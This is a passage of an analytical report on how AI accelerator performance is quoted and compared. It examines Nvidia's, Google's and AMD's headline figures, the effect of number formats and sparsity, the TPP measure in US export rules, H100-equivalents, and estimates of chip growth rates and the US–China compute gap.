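| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | | 2 |

"Complex instructions" are mainly the ones that drive tensor cores. Dally estimates that fetching an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while one 16-bit multiply-accumulate takes 1.5. A chip that issues a separate instruction for each multiply-accumulate therefore uses 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. The V100's matrix instruction performs 64 multiply-accumulates at once and cuts the overhead to 22%. Dally put the overhead at about 11% for current GPUs in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

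Dally attributes a threefold gain in performance per watt to manufacturing, as the process went from "28-nanometer" to "4-nanometer", although the ratio between those two figures is seven. He noted that the spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks matters most, shrank by slightly less than threefold.

The 2024 version adds a factor for die size. Dally said in the lecture that "we kind of cheated a little bit", because Blackwell's "one GPU" is two dies. His 2024 slides also give a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency over the same 12 years, which implies that a GPU now draws about four times as much power.

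### Two ways to credit number formats

The H100's dense FP8 peak is 4 times its TF32 peak. If TF32 stands in for 32-bit arithmetic, the gain from the K20X to the H100 is 126 × 4 × 2, where 4 is the format factor. Dally's factor for number representation is 16, four times as large.

The two numbers differ because Dally reasons from energy, while the 126 compares the two chips as Nvidia built them. The energy of a multiplication falls roughly with the square of the number's width, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it to about a sixteenth. Dally's other factors except sparsity multiply to 31, roughly the gain Nvidia could have achieved if it had stayed with 32-bit numbers. The 126 is higher partly because TF32 is a shortened format with a small multiplier. On the H100's ordinary FP32 cores, the gain over the K20X is only 17 times.

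The identity therefore removes only the difference between the formats in which a vendor quotes its chips, and other benefits of shorter numbers remain. Dally attributes more of the thousandfold gain to number formats than the identity does.

His factors are rough, however. In the lecture he described the steps from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8 as gains of 4 each, and the step to 4 bits as almost another 4. Those multiply to nearly 64, but his total for all three steps is 32. Using 64 would give an overall gain of 9,600, about twice the actual one. He seems to have assigned the last step whatever factor was left over, which would be 2.

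### Is it progress?

The 2024 version of Huang's law mixes bit widths, which Del Sozzo and colleagues call "certainly incorrect" as a basis for prediction. It also uses only five GPUs or architectures and misses many years and devices. It implies growth of 138% a year, which is 65 percentage points above Del Sozzo and colleagues' highest estimate, for the sparse FP16 figures of all Nvidia data-center GPUs.

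Most of the difference comes from changes in number format and sparsity. Without them, the growth rate on Huang's chart falls to 84% a year, still above their 73%. The rest comes from starting the chart just before tensor cores were introduced. From the V100 to Blackwell, dense 16-bit throughput grew 53% a year.

Nvidia would probably answer that these gains are design achievements, which is how Merritt presents them. In the days of Moore's law, engineers could rely on smaller transistors, whereas each new GPU now needs fresh inventions. By Dally's figures, the manufacturing process contributed a factor of 3 to the 5,000-fold gain, so nearly everything else had to come from design or from using more silicon.

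That answer is right about the causes but is a weaker defense of the headline number. The gain from complex instructions remains in the common-precision figure, so it doesn't need defending. Shorter formats speed up the models that use them, but by less than the ratio of peak throughputs. The case for sparsity is poor. Merritt writes that it simplifies a model's weights without compromising accuracy, but Qin and Lee and colleagues found large losses when they pruned current language models without retraining.

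Dally expects the law to continue, and his 2024 slides forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Some of that gain would not appear in peak throughput figures. For example, he proposes 4-bit logarithmic numbers, whose worst rounding error is 9%, against 13% for a similar 4-bit floating-point format. They would make 4-bit arithmetic usable in more places but not nominally faster, whereas headline figures so far have reflected nominal speed without wider usability.

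### Nvidia's generations from the A100 to the B300

The same method works on single generations. The table gives peaks in trillions of operations per second for the H100 SXM module and the standalone B200 and B300. Dense BF16 is 312 for the A100, 989 for the H100 and about 2,250 for both the B200 and the B300. The B200 and B300 figures are half the chips' dense FP8 rate, which did not change between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Del Sozzo and colleagues give that rate as 4,500 for the B300.

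| Step | Headline figures | Headline ratio | Dense BF16 ratio | Dense BF16 ratio per die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 to H100 | 1,248 (sparse INT8) to 3,958 (sparse FP8) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| H100 to B200 | 3,958 (sparse FP8) to about 18,000 (sparse FP4) | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| B200 to B300 | about 18,000 (sparse FP4) to 14,000 (dense FP4) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 to B300, both dense | about 9,000 (FP4) to 14,000 (FP4) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

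The headline ratio from the A100 to the H100 is accurate if the A100's figure is the 8-bit one on Dally's chart. Huang's chart used FP16 for the A100 and FP8 for the H100. With the A100's sparse FP16 figure of 624, the ratio becomes 6.3, and with its dense figure of 312, it becomes 12.7. A reader could find any of these three ratios in print for the same two chips.

The step to the B200 is smaller than the one before it, although it looks larger. The headline gain of 4.5 times is a factor of 2 from FP4 multiplied by a factor of 2.3 from common-precision throughput. The second die accounts for a factor of 2 within that 2.3, leaving a gain of 14% per die in about two years. For the GB200 version, the gain per die is 26%. Each die is about as large as the H100's, so the gain per square millimeter is similar.

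According to Dally's lecture, one reason for the small gain is that Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same manufacturing process. Nvidia also used part of the silicon for FP4, which does not increase BF16 throughput. A buyer who pays per package still gets 2.3 times the throughput, but repeating that gain the same way would take four dies.

The B300 is the only case in the table where the headline figure understates the gain, because Nvidia switched from a sparse figure to a dense one. In the identity, the ratio is 1.0 × 1.56 × 0.5. The 1.0 is the ratio at 16 bits, so a developer who trains in BF16 gets no extra arithmetic throughput. The 1.56 reflects a larger advantage for FP4, and the 0.5 reflects the loss of the sparsity factor.

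Nvidia labels sparse figures inconsistently. Dally's 2023 slide on the H100 gives dense and sparse figures side by side for FP16 and FP8. His 2024 slide on the B200 lists 10 petaflops in FP8 and 20 in FP4 without noting that both are sparse. Del Sozzo and colleagues found Nvidia's public documentation for Blackwell less complete than for earlier architectures and had to infer some values. They derived the figures for single B200 and B300 GPUs from those for Nvidia's multi-GPU HGX systems.

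### Google's Ironwood

Google designs its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) chips for its own data centers and rents them to cloud customers. The seventh generation, Ironwood, was the first to run FP8 natively. When Google made it available in November 2025, *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025) advertised a tenfold gain in peak performance over the 2023 TPU v5p, without naming a number format.

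The specifications in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* explain the factor of ten. The table gives peaks in teraflops. Trillium is the smaller sixth-generation chip.

| Comparison | Ironwood | Earlier chip | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPU v5p, FP8 against BF16 | 4,614 | 459 | 10.1 |
| TPU v5p, both BF16 | 2,307 | 459 | 5.0 |
| TPU v5p, both BF16, per die | 1,154 | 459 | 2.5 |
| Trillium, FP8 against BF16 | 4,614 | 918 | 5.0 |
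| Trillium, both BF16 | 2,307 | 918 | 2.5 |

The per-die row divides Ironwood's figure by two because Ironwood is the first TPU with two compute dies (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, *Ironwood*, 2025). Only two years separate the v5p from Ironwood, so the doubling time depends heavily on the row chosen. It is 0.60 years for the headline comparison, 0.86 in BF16 and 1.5 per die.

Google's factor of ten does hold for the peak throughput of an FP8 model. The v5p has to emulate FP8, and Google Cloud's table lists its FP8 rate as 459 teraflops, the same as its BF16 rate. But the v5p also has a faster 8-bit integer mode. The Next Platform's *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) puts a full v5p pod (Google's name for a group of directly linked TPUs) at 8.22 exaflops (8,220 petaflops) in INT8, twice its BF16 rate. The gain was therefore fivefold for customers who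 already served their models in INT8, as it was for those who stayed in BF16.

Google likewise advertised Ironwood as having five times the peak throughput of the previous generation, Trillium, which matches the ratio of Ironwood's FP8 figure to Trillium's BF16 figure. When both chips are measured in BF16, the gain is 2.5 times. Vahdat and Lohmeyer also claim that Ironwood has more than 4 times Trillium's performance in training and inference, which is still plausible because memory bandwidth rose 4.5 times.

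*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by Google's engineers, is clearer. It gives the gain per chip since 2017 as about 100 times and adds in the same sentence that the gain is about 50 times in BF16. It also reports a gain of 3,600 times per pod, which is the product of 36 times as many chips, a factor of 2 for FP8, a factor of 2 for two dies per chip, and a gain of 25 times per die. The paper's figure of nearly 100% for the annual growth of pod performance is too low, since a gain of 3,600 times in eight years is 178% a year.

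### Ironwood and El Capitan

When Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, it rated a pod of 9,216 chips at 42.5 exaflops, more than 24 times the 1.7 exaflops of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer (*Ironwood*, 2025). The passage with this comparison doesn't name a number format, but captions to charts further down mention FP8.

El Capitan's figure is for FP64, as DatacenterDynamics (2025) noted. TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster than the world's best* (2025) quotes Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform, who pointed out that Google had compared a theoretical peak with El Capitan's sustained speed on Linpack, the standard supercomputer benchmark. He called the comparison "perfectly silly".

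The identity needs one more factor here, for measured against theoretical speed. El Capitan's theoretical FP64 peak is 2.746 exaflops, according to *Colossus versus El Capitan*, 1.58 times its Linpack result. Prickett Morgan estimated its FP8 peak at 87.36 exaflops, or 31.8 times its FP64 peak. Google's ratio then breaks down as follows:

24.4 = 0.49 × 31.8 × 1.58

The first term compares the two systems like for like in FP8, where El Capitan has about twice the peak throughput of an Ironwood pod. The ratio is the same in 16-bit formats. El Capitan is ahead because it is bigger, with 44,544 AMD chips. Google could reasonably have claimed that a single Ironwood chip has 2.4 times the FP8 peak of one of those AMD chips.

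Google's specifications list only BF16 and FP8 peaks for Ironwood, so they don't allow a comparison with El Capitan in FP64. The laboratory that runs El Capitan needs FP64 for its simulations, so an FP8 peak is a poor measure of the machine's performance on that work.

Google's labels became clearer in August 2025, when Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy marked both the 42.5 exaflops and the 4,614 teraflops as FP8. But in the same presentation they repeated the tenfold gain over the v5p without mentioning that the older chip's figure was for BF16.

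### GeForce RTX 50 cards and "AI TOPS"

Nvidia rates its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", trillions of operations per second for AI work. The name doesn't specify the number format, so the format can change between generations while the label stays the same. The RTX 5090, released in 2025, is rated at 3,352 AI TOPS, about 2.5 times the 1,321 of its predecessor, the RTX 4090.

The 5090's figure is for FP4 and the 4090's is for FP8. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, the 5090 reaches 1,676 teraflops in FP8, only 27% more than the 4090. The headline gain is therefore a factor of 1.27 at equal precision, multiplied by 2 for the move from FP8 to FP4. If both figures assume sparsity, as Nvidia's 1-petaflop rating for the GB10 does, the sparsity factor is 1.

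Nvidia's materials varied in how clearly they linked AI TOPS figures to FP4. A slide in Nvidia's *Blackwell Architecture* puts "High Speed FP4" next to 4,000 AI TOPS, though that is 19% more than the 5090 delivers. Nvidia's *How GeForce RTX 50 Series GPUs Are Built to Supercharge Generative AI* advertises 3,352 AI TOPS and mentions FP4 support elsewhere, without connecting the two. A TechPowerUp forum user started the thread *Is NVIDIA comparing FP4 vs FP8 in the consumer site' Specs table* after noticing that AI TOPS had roughly doubled on much the same manufacturing process. The user could find no note about formats in Nvidia's specifications table.

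Some owners will get most of the advertised gain. In Nvidia's measurements, the image model FLUX.1-dev ran about 1.7 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Combined with the 27% gain, that would make a 5090 in FP4 about 2.2 times as fast as a 4090 in FP8, if arithmetic were the only bottleneck. For a model without a good 4-bit version, the expected gain is 27%.

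## Ways of putting different chips on one scale

Two Nvidia chips can be compared in BF16 by dividing one's peak throughput by the other's. Ranking chips from several vendors, or adding up all the AI chips in a country, is harder because the chips support different number formats. Analysts and regulators have several ways of expressing a chip's performance as a single number, and the results can differ widely. Nvidia's B300, for example, counts as 2.3 to 7.1 H100s depending on the method.

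The table gives the dense peaks of six chips in trillions of operations per second. Ironwood is Google's 2025 TPU. The MI355X is AMD's competitor to Blackwell, and its figures are AMD's published ratings. An empty cell means the vendor lists no peak for that width. Ratios, TPP values and chip counts below are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

| Bits | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | MI355X | Ironwood |
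| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,517 | 2,307 |
| 8 | 624 (INT8) | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 5,033 | 4,614 |
| 6 | | | 4,500 | 4,500 | 10,066 | |
| 4 | 1,248 (INT4) | | 9,000 | 14,000 | 10,066 | |

### One format, or each chip's smallest

The simplest scale is dense throughput at a precision all the chips support. In BF16, the B300 has 2.3 times the peak dense throughput of the H100, and the MI355X has 2.5 times. This is the right comparison for a developer who works in BF16. It also suits long-run studies of chip design because it doesn't require judging how useful each new format is.

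A BF16 scale leaves out gains in formats that users adopt later. The B300 gets the same BF16 score as the B200, although its FP4 peak is 56% higher. If most customers move to 4-bit formats, a BF16 scale will describe work that few of them do.

The scale also doesn't work when a chip lacks the chosen format. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, studied Nvidia's export chips in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The study mainly compares chips in FP8, because frontier developers used FP8 more than FP4 even on Blackwell, but it uses FP16 for the A100 and V100, which have no FP8 mode. It also seems to use a sparse figure for the A100 by mistake. It lists a server with eight A100s at 5 petaflops, which is eight times the sparse 624 teraflops, while its other servers have dense figures. This error doubles the A100's score but doesn't affect the estimates for newer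 chips.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's survey of AI accelerators instead compares chips using the lowest-precision format each one supports. A new format then counts as soon as a chip supports it, which gives a fair upper bound for a customer who always uses the smallest format available. However, the resulting ratios mix formats. The B300 counts as 7.1 H100s because its 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second are divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second.

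Mixing number formats can change how much of a data center's computing power is attributed to each chip generation. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GB200s. IFP calculates that the Hoppers supplied over 70% of its computing power in FP8. If the GB200s are counted at their FP4 rate, the Hopper share falls to 57%, whether or not xAI ran anything in FP4.

The lowest-format scale can also understate progress, because vendors sometimes drop a format. The A100 can multiply 4-bit integers, but Nvidia removed that mode from the H100. On this scale, the H100's peak throughput is 1.6 times the A100's, half the ratio in any format that both chips support.

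### The measure in US export rules

Regulators need a number they can calculate for any chip from its documentation, without knowing what customers will run on it. US export rules use *Total Processing Performance* (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, defines TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as "2 × 'MacTOPS' × 'bit length of the operation', aggregated over all processing units" on the chip.

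MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The 2 converts these to operations, so for most purposes the definition amounts to

TPP = dense peak throughput (in trillions) × bit width

The notes to the definition settle several questions that vendors' announcements often leave open:

- The bit width is that of the wider input, so multiplying FP4 weights by FP8 activations counts as an 8-bit operation.
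- The throughput is the highest value the manufacturer claims for the chip.
- For a chip with several formats, the format with the highest TPP counts.
- For a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices, only the dense rate counts.

The dense-only note removes much of the marketing problem. Rubin's 50 petaflops and Blackwell's 20 don't affect their TPP, because both are sparse figures.

In the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a data-center chip under the strictest controls. The rule's example is a chip that reaches 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just above that threshold.

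A limit on TPP alone would let a company sell several small chips in place of one large one. The rule therefore also uses *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters, excluding dies made with older, planar transistors. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92. Looser controls start at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

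Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down Hopper chip for China, to stay below these limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density, on a die of the H100's size, is 2.9, each just under a threshold. A vendor can therefore design a chip to fall just within such a measure. The H20 kept fast memory, and IFP considers it highly competitive on price for some inference work despite its low arithmetic throughput.

TPP is still the regulators' unit in late 2026, and two rules from this year rely on it:

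- *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which the Bureau issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies with a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 gigabytes per second.
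- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies use remotely. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the exporter needs a license if it knows that the data center will give such a company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule took effect on November 19, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

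The bandwidth limit in the January rule covers a gap that the H20 exposed, since TPP ignores memory.

### Where TPP breaks down

Multiplying throughput by bit width is meant to make formats comparable. If throughput doubles whenever the bit width halves, the product is the same at every width, so it doesn't matter which format the regulator picks. The table shows this product for the six chips and for Rubin. A chip's TPP is the highest number in its row.

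| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | | |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 56,000 |
| MI355X | 40,272 | 40,264 | 60,396 | 40,264 |
| Ironwood | 36,912 | 36,912 | | |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 105,000 | 140,000 |

The A100 and the H100 fit the rule almost perfectly, and TPP worked well when they were the main chips in question. The B300 does not fit, because Nvidia raised its FP4 rate and left the other rates alone. That change made its TPP 56% higher than the B200's. The B300's TPP of 56,000 is 3.5 times the H100's, while its BF16 product of 36,000 is only 2.3 times the H100's. IFP lists a server with eight B300s at 108 petaflops in FP4, or 13,500 teraflops per chip, which would make the TPP 54,000.

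The rule fails for Rubin at 8 bits and for the MI355X at 6 bits. The MI355X runs FP6 as fast as FP4, so its highest product of throughput and bit width comes from FP6, which gives it a higher TPP than the B300. FP6 throughput is a poor guide to the chip's value, since the open models discussed earlier use 4- or 8-bit formats.

IFP criticizes TPP for treating operations in different formats as directly comparable. That is slightly unfair, since TPP counts a 4-bit operation as only a quarter of a 16-bit one. But this weight is too high for a B300 whose owner never uses FP4, and too low for a B200 whose owner does, because FP4 adds nothing to the B200's score. For example, the B200 and Ironwood have nearly the same TPP, although the B200 can run 4-bit models at about twice Ironwood's best rate.

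It takes about 758 H100s to reach the law's limit of 12 million TPP, but only 214 B300s. The B300 figure would be 333 if it were calculated from the chip's 8- or 16-bit rates. For Rubin the number is 86, slightly more than one rack of 72.

The limit of 21,000 in the January rule gives an even sharper case. The B30A, a chip that Nvidia proposed for China, has roughly half the performance of the B300, according to IFP. Half of 56,000 is 28,000, which is over the limit, but half of 36,000 is 18,000, which is under it. So the B30A would fail the TPP test only because of its FP4 rate. (It has a separate problem, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States.)

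Despite these faults, TPP has advantages for a regulator. It excludes sparsity, needs no data on customers and errs toward catching a chip that is unusually fast in one format. If FP4 becomes standard, a regulator who had ignored the B300's FP4 rate would have let through a much more powerful chip than intended. The same features make TPP a poor way to estimate how much work a set of chips does today.

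### H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is a chip's throughput divided by that of an H100. The unit is easy to picture and add up, but it is ambiguous unless the author names the number format. All the scales in this section can be expressed in H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI uses the unit in its estimates of chip sales. It currently divides a chip's highest rating in any format of 8 bits or more by the H100's rating on the same basis, so FP4 ratings don't count. In 2024, Epoch used 16-bit throughput for such comparisons.

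Switching from the 16-bit to the 8-bit basis made no difference for most chips, because their 8-bit rate is twice their 16-bit rate, as the H100's is. The A100 is worth 0.32 H100s either way. Rubin is the big exception, at 4.0 H100s on the 16-bit basis and 8.8 on the 8-bit basis. A data series on the 8-bit basis will jump when Rubin enters it, and some of that jump will reflect the growing use of 8-bit formats rather than faster 16-bit arithmetic.

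H100-equivalents are most useful for totals, where counting chips without weighting them would be much worse. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, with the combined throughput of 530,000 H100s. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips come to about 930,000 H100-equivalents. Across all the companies it covers, Epoch estimates 2025 sales at over 10 million H100-equivalents.

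Some details of Epoch's method affect the results. For Blackwell, it uses the specifications of GB200 and GB300 systems because most of the chips ship in that form. It therefore counts a Blackwell GPU as 2.5 H100s, while a standalone B200 would count as 2.3. Epoch also accepts 8-bit integer ratings for chips that lack FP8, which gives the A100 0.32 times the H100's throughput. That figure is correct for an A100 running a model in INT8, but one that has to run an FP8 model in BF16 has only 0.16 times the H100's throughput.

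For Chinese chips, the specifications may introduce more error than the choice of scale. Reports give the Siyuan 590, made by the Beijing company Cambricon, 512 trillion operations per second in INT8, 345 trillion in FP16 and a TPP of 4,493. These figures are 0.26, 0.35 and 0.28 times the H100's, respectively. They are inconsistent under the doubling rule, so at least one is probably wrong or refers to a different version. Epoch AI uses the INT8 figure for the Siyuan 590, but models a range for Huawei's 910B because published 16-bit ratings run from 280 to 400 teraflops.

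### Weights taken from workloads

A scale can also follow what users do. Extending the earlier speed-ratio formula to several formats, with s as each format's share of the workload's operations, gives

effective throughput = 1 / (s16/P16 + s8/P8 + s4/P4)

P is the dense peak in each format. A simple average of the peaks would be too high, because a chip spends most of its time on the slow operations. If a chip lacks a format, it does that format's share of the work in the next larger one.

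Nvidia's method for 4-bit training keeps about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, which suggests two simple mixes. In the FP8 mix, 15% of operations are in BF16 and the rest in FP8. In the FP4 mix, the rest are in FP4. For the B300 and the FP4 mix, the calculation is

1 / (0.15/2,250 + 0.85/14,000) = 7,850 trillion operations per second

The H100 has to run the FP4 share in FP8 and reaches 1,721 trillion operations per second, so the B300 is equivalent to 4.6 H100s. The A100 has to run both mixes entirely in BF16. This table compares the six chips on every scale, with the H100 set to 1.

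| Scale | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | MI355X | Ironwood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense BF16 | 0.32 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Lowest supported format | 0.63 | 1 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| TPP | 0.32 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Highest rating at 8 bits or more | 0.32 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| FP8 training mix | 0.18 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| FP4 training mix | 0.18 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

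The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. The MI355X beats the B300 by 12% in BF16 and by 8% in TPP, but the B300 leads by 13% in the FP4 mix and by 39% when each chip runs in its lowest-precision format. Ironwood has the same score on every scale because it has the same two formats as the H100 and the same ratio between them.

Weighting by workload is probably the best method in principle for estimating how much computing people get from their chips, because it counts a format only when users adopt it. The weights are hard to determine, since many developers keep their formats secret, and inference and training use different mixes. Scores also change over time. The same B300 goes from 2.3 to 4.6 H100s as its owner moves from the FP8 mix to the FP4 mix, which is reasonable in an estimate of useful computing but unworkable in a legal threshold. The calculation also treats a 4-bit operation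 as equal to a 16-bit one, so it needs a correction for any loss of model quality.

None of the scales reflects memory. The H200 and the H100 get identical scores in every row, yet the H200's memory is about 40% faster. IFP notes that Nvidia reports the H200 is up to twice as fast at running language models. When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, a B300 is equivalent to about 2.4 H100s or 1.7 H200s, whatever its FP4 rate.

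### The US lead over China and the H200

In December 2025, IFP estimated what would happen if the United States let Nvidia sell H200s to China without limits. It measured the US advantage as the ratio of American to Chinese AI computing power produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the advantage would be 21 to 49 times. Unrestricted exports would reduce it to 1.2 to 6.7 times.

China would remain far behind at a ratio of 6.7 but would be close to parity at 1.2. This range reflects uncertainty about both which number format to count and how many chips China would buy. The detailed results show the two effects separately.

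| What counts for Blackwell chips | No exports or smuggling | Unrestricted exports, least Chinese demand | Unrestricted exports, most Chinese demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP8 throughput | 21 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| FP4 throughput | 49 | 6.7 | 2.1 |

The main text gives 1.3 where the summary gives 1.2. It also applies the FP4 assumption to the range from 4.0 to 1.3, which must be a mistake, because counting FP4 raises the American total far more than the Chinese one.

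With exports allowed, the level of demand changes the advantage by a factor of 3.1 to 3.2, and the number format changes it by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, demand accounts for about 70% of the range and FP4 for about 30%. The demand part also includes an assumption that, in some scenarios, making chips for China leaves fewer for American buyers, because H200s and Blackwells use the same limited memory, packaging and factory capacity.

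The effect of FP4 comes from a simple weighting. IFP uses a B300 running in FP8 as its unit. If companies can exploit FP4, each B300 counts as three units, because its FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate. Nvidia chips make up 63% of the American total. IFP treats another 7% as capable of 4-bit work, which is about half of Google's TPUs, on the grounds that TPUs support 4-bit integers for inference. (Google lists no 4-bit peak for Ironwood, so even that may be generous.) If the Nvidia share triples and the TPU share doubles, the total grows by

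0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 = 2.33

This is exactly the ratio of 49 to 21. The factor is smaller once exports are allowed, because IFP assumes China also smuggles in some Blackwells, and their weight triples too. The numbers would fit if smuggled Blackwells made up about a fifth of China's new computing power at FP8 rates.

An earlier IFP estimate for the case without exports used TPP and put the advantage at 31 times. This falls between the other two results because TPP counts the B300 at 1.5 times its FP8 rate, rather than one or three times. The American lead is therefore 21, 31 or 49 times depending on the scale, with little or no difference in the chips.

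A weight of 3 is too high for training even if every developer adopts FP4, because some layers stay in BF16. In the mixes above, moving from FP8 to FP4 makes a B300 only 2.0 times as fast. Using a weight of 2 instead of 3 for Nvidia's chips lowers the advantage without exports from 49 to about 36.

The gain from FP4 arithmetic may be even smaller in inference. Industry experts told IFP that models with mixed precision, such as gpt-oss, have to run on Blackwell's FP8 circuits. When memory is the bottleneck, an H200 can store weights in FP4, do the arithmetic in FP8 and reduce memory traffic as much as a Blackwell chip does.

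The FP8 row was therefore the better estimate when IFP published it. Nvidia has since trained large models in NVFP4, so FP4 should now get some weight, but much less than it would if all Nvidia chips were credited with a threefold gain.

The highest-demand column probably understates the American lead, because the exports that Washington later allowed are restricted. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Such effects on American supply lowered the ratio in some of IFP's scenarios.

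## How the choice of figure changes estimated doubling times

The estimated American lead over China depended on which number format IFP used to count a B300. Growth rates depend on the same kind of choice, and its effect compounds over time. Excluding Huang's law, published growth rates for AI chip throughput range from about 20% to 73% a year, which correspond to doubling times of 3.8 and 1.3 years (own calculations, like all figures below without a named source).

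Most of these estimates differ in several ways, including the chips and years they cover, so the best evidence comes from cases where only the kind of peak figure changes.

### Dense and sparse figures for the same chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, once with dense figures and once with sparse ones. The two series are identical up to 2019, but the sparse figures are twice the dense ones from the A100's generation on.

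| Quantity | Dense: growth per year | Dense: doubling time (years) | Sparse: growth per year | Sparse: doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 throughput | 62.3% | 1.43 | 73% | 1.27 |
| FP32 throughput | 51.4% | 1.67 | 61% | 1.46 |
| FP16 throughput per dollar | 40.8% | 2.03 | 49.7% | 1.72 |
| FP32 throughput per dollar | 31.3% | 2.55 | 39.6% | 2.08 |

The sample sizes and goodness of fit in the paper imply 90% confidence intervals for growth of about 58–67% for dense FP16, 69–77% for sparse FP16, 48–55% for dense FP32 and 38–44% for dense FP16 per dollar. These intervals are approximate because the paper uses a more robust kind of standard error. The results barely depend on any one chip. The first version of the study, which Del Sozzo and colleagues published in January 2026, covered 101 GPUs and estimated dense FP16 growth at 61.9%.

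The dense and sparse intervals for FP16 don't overlap, but this matters less than it seems because both series contain the same chips. An unrepresentative sample would shift both rates in the same direction, and the difference between them depends only on when the chips with a sparse mode came out.

Sparsity therefore adds nearly the same amount in all four rows, about 0.09 doublings a year, or one extra doubling every 11 years. Nvidia introduced its sparse mode only once in the 18 years of data, so comparing just the first and last chips would add 1/18, or 0.056, doublings a year. The effect on the fitted line is larger because the jump comes partway through the series. If chips came out at an even pace over T years, a doubling at the midpoint would add 1.5/T doublings a year to the fitted trend instead of 1/T.

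The same 0.09 doublings shorten the doubling time more when growth is slow. The reduction is about two months for FP16 throughput and almost six months for FP32 throughput per dollar.

The choice of chips has a smaller effect here. For the fastest GPU of each year, dense FP16 throughput grew 68.7% a year, about 6 percentage points more than for all GPUs, but prices rose 22.7% a year, compared with 14.8% for all GPUs. Throughput per dollar for the fastest chips therefore grew only about 37% a year, 3 or 4 points less than for all GPUs. Switching to sparse figures raises both measures by 9 to 11 points.

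The per-dollar estimates are less reliable than those for throughput alone. Nvidia doesn't usually publish prices for its top data-center GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues left out a third of their sample for lack of a price.

### What a "16-bit" series contains

Even the dense FP16 series mixes three kinds of figures. Nvidia's data-center GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 figures for those years. For the P100 of 2016 they use FP16 on ordinary cores, which is twice as fast as FP32. From the V100 of 2017 onward they use FP16 on tensor cores, which on that chip is four times as fast as FP16 on ordinary cores. Together, the two switches multiply the figure by 8 in about two years.

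The FP32 series has a similar break in 2020, when it changes both number format and arithmetic unit, from FP32 on ordinary cores to TF32 on tensor cores. This change raises the A100's figure about eightfold.

Del Sozzo and colleagues defend using FP32 figures for pre-2016 chips, arguing that these chips emulated 16-bit arithmetic at FP32 speed. This is reasonable because the figure reflects the throughput a user with 16-bit data could get. But it also means the growth rate includes the one-time gain from adding FP16 hardware.

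The table compares the first chip, the C870 (2007), with the last, Blackwell Ultra (2025), to show how much these switches contribute. The C870 had a peak of 0.35 teraflops.

| What counts in 2025 | Peak (teraflops) | Gain since 2007 | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 80 | 229 | 2.3 |
| TF32, tensor cores, dense | 1,125 | 3,200 | 1.5 |
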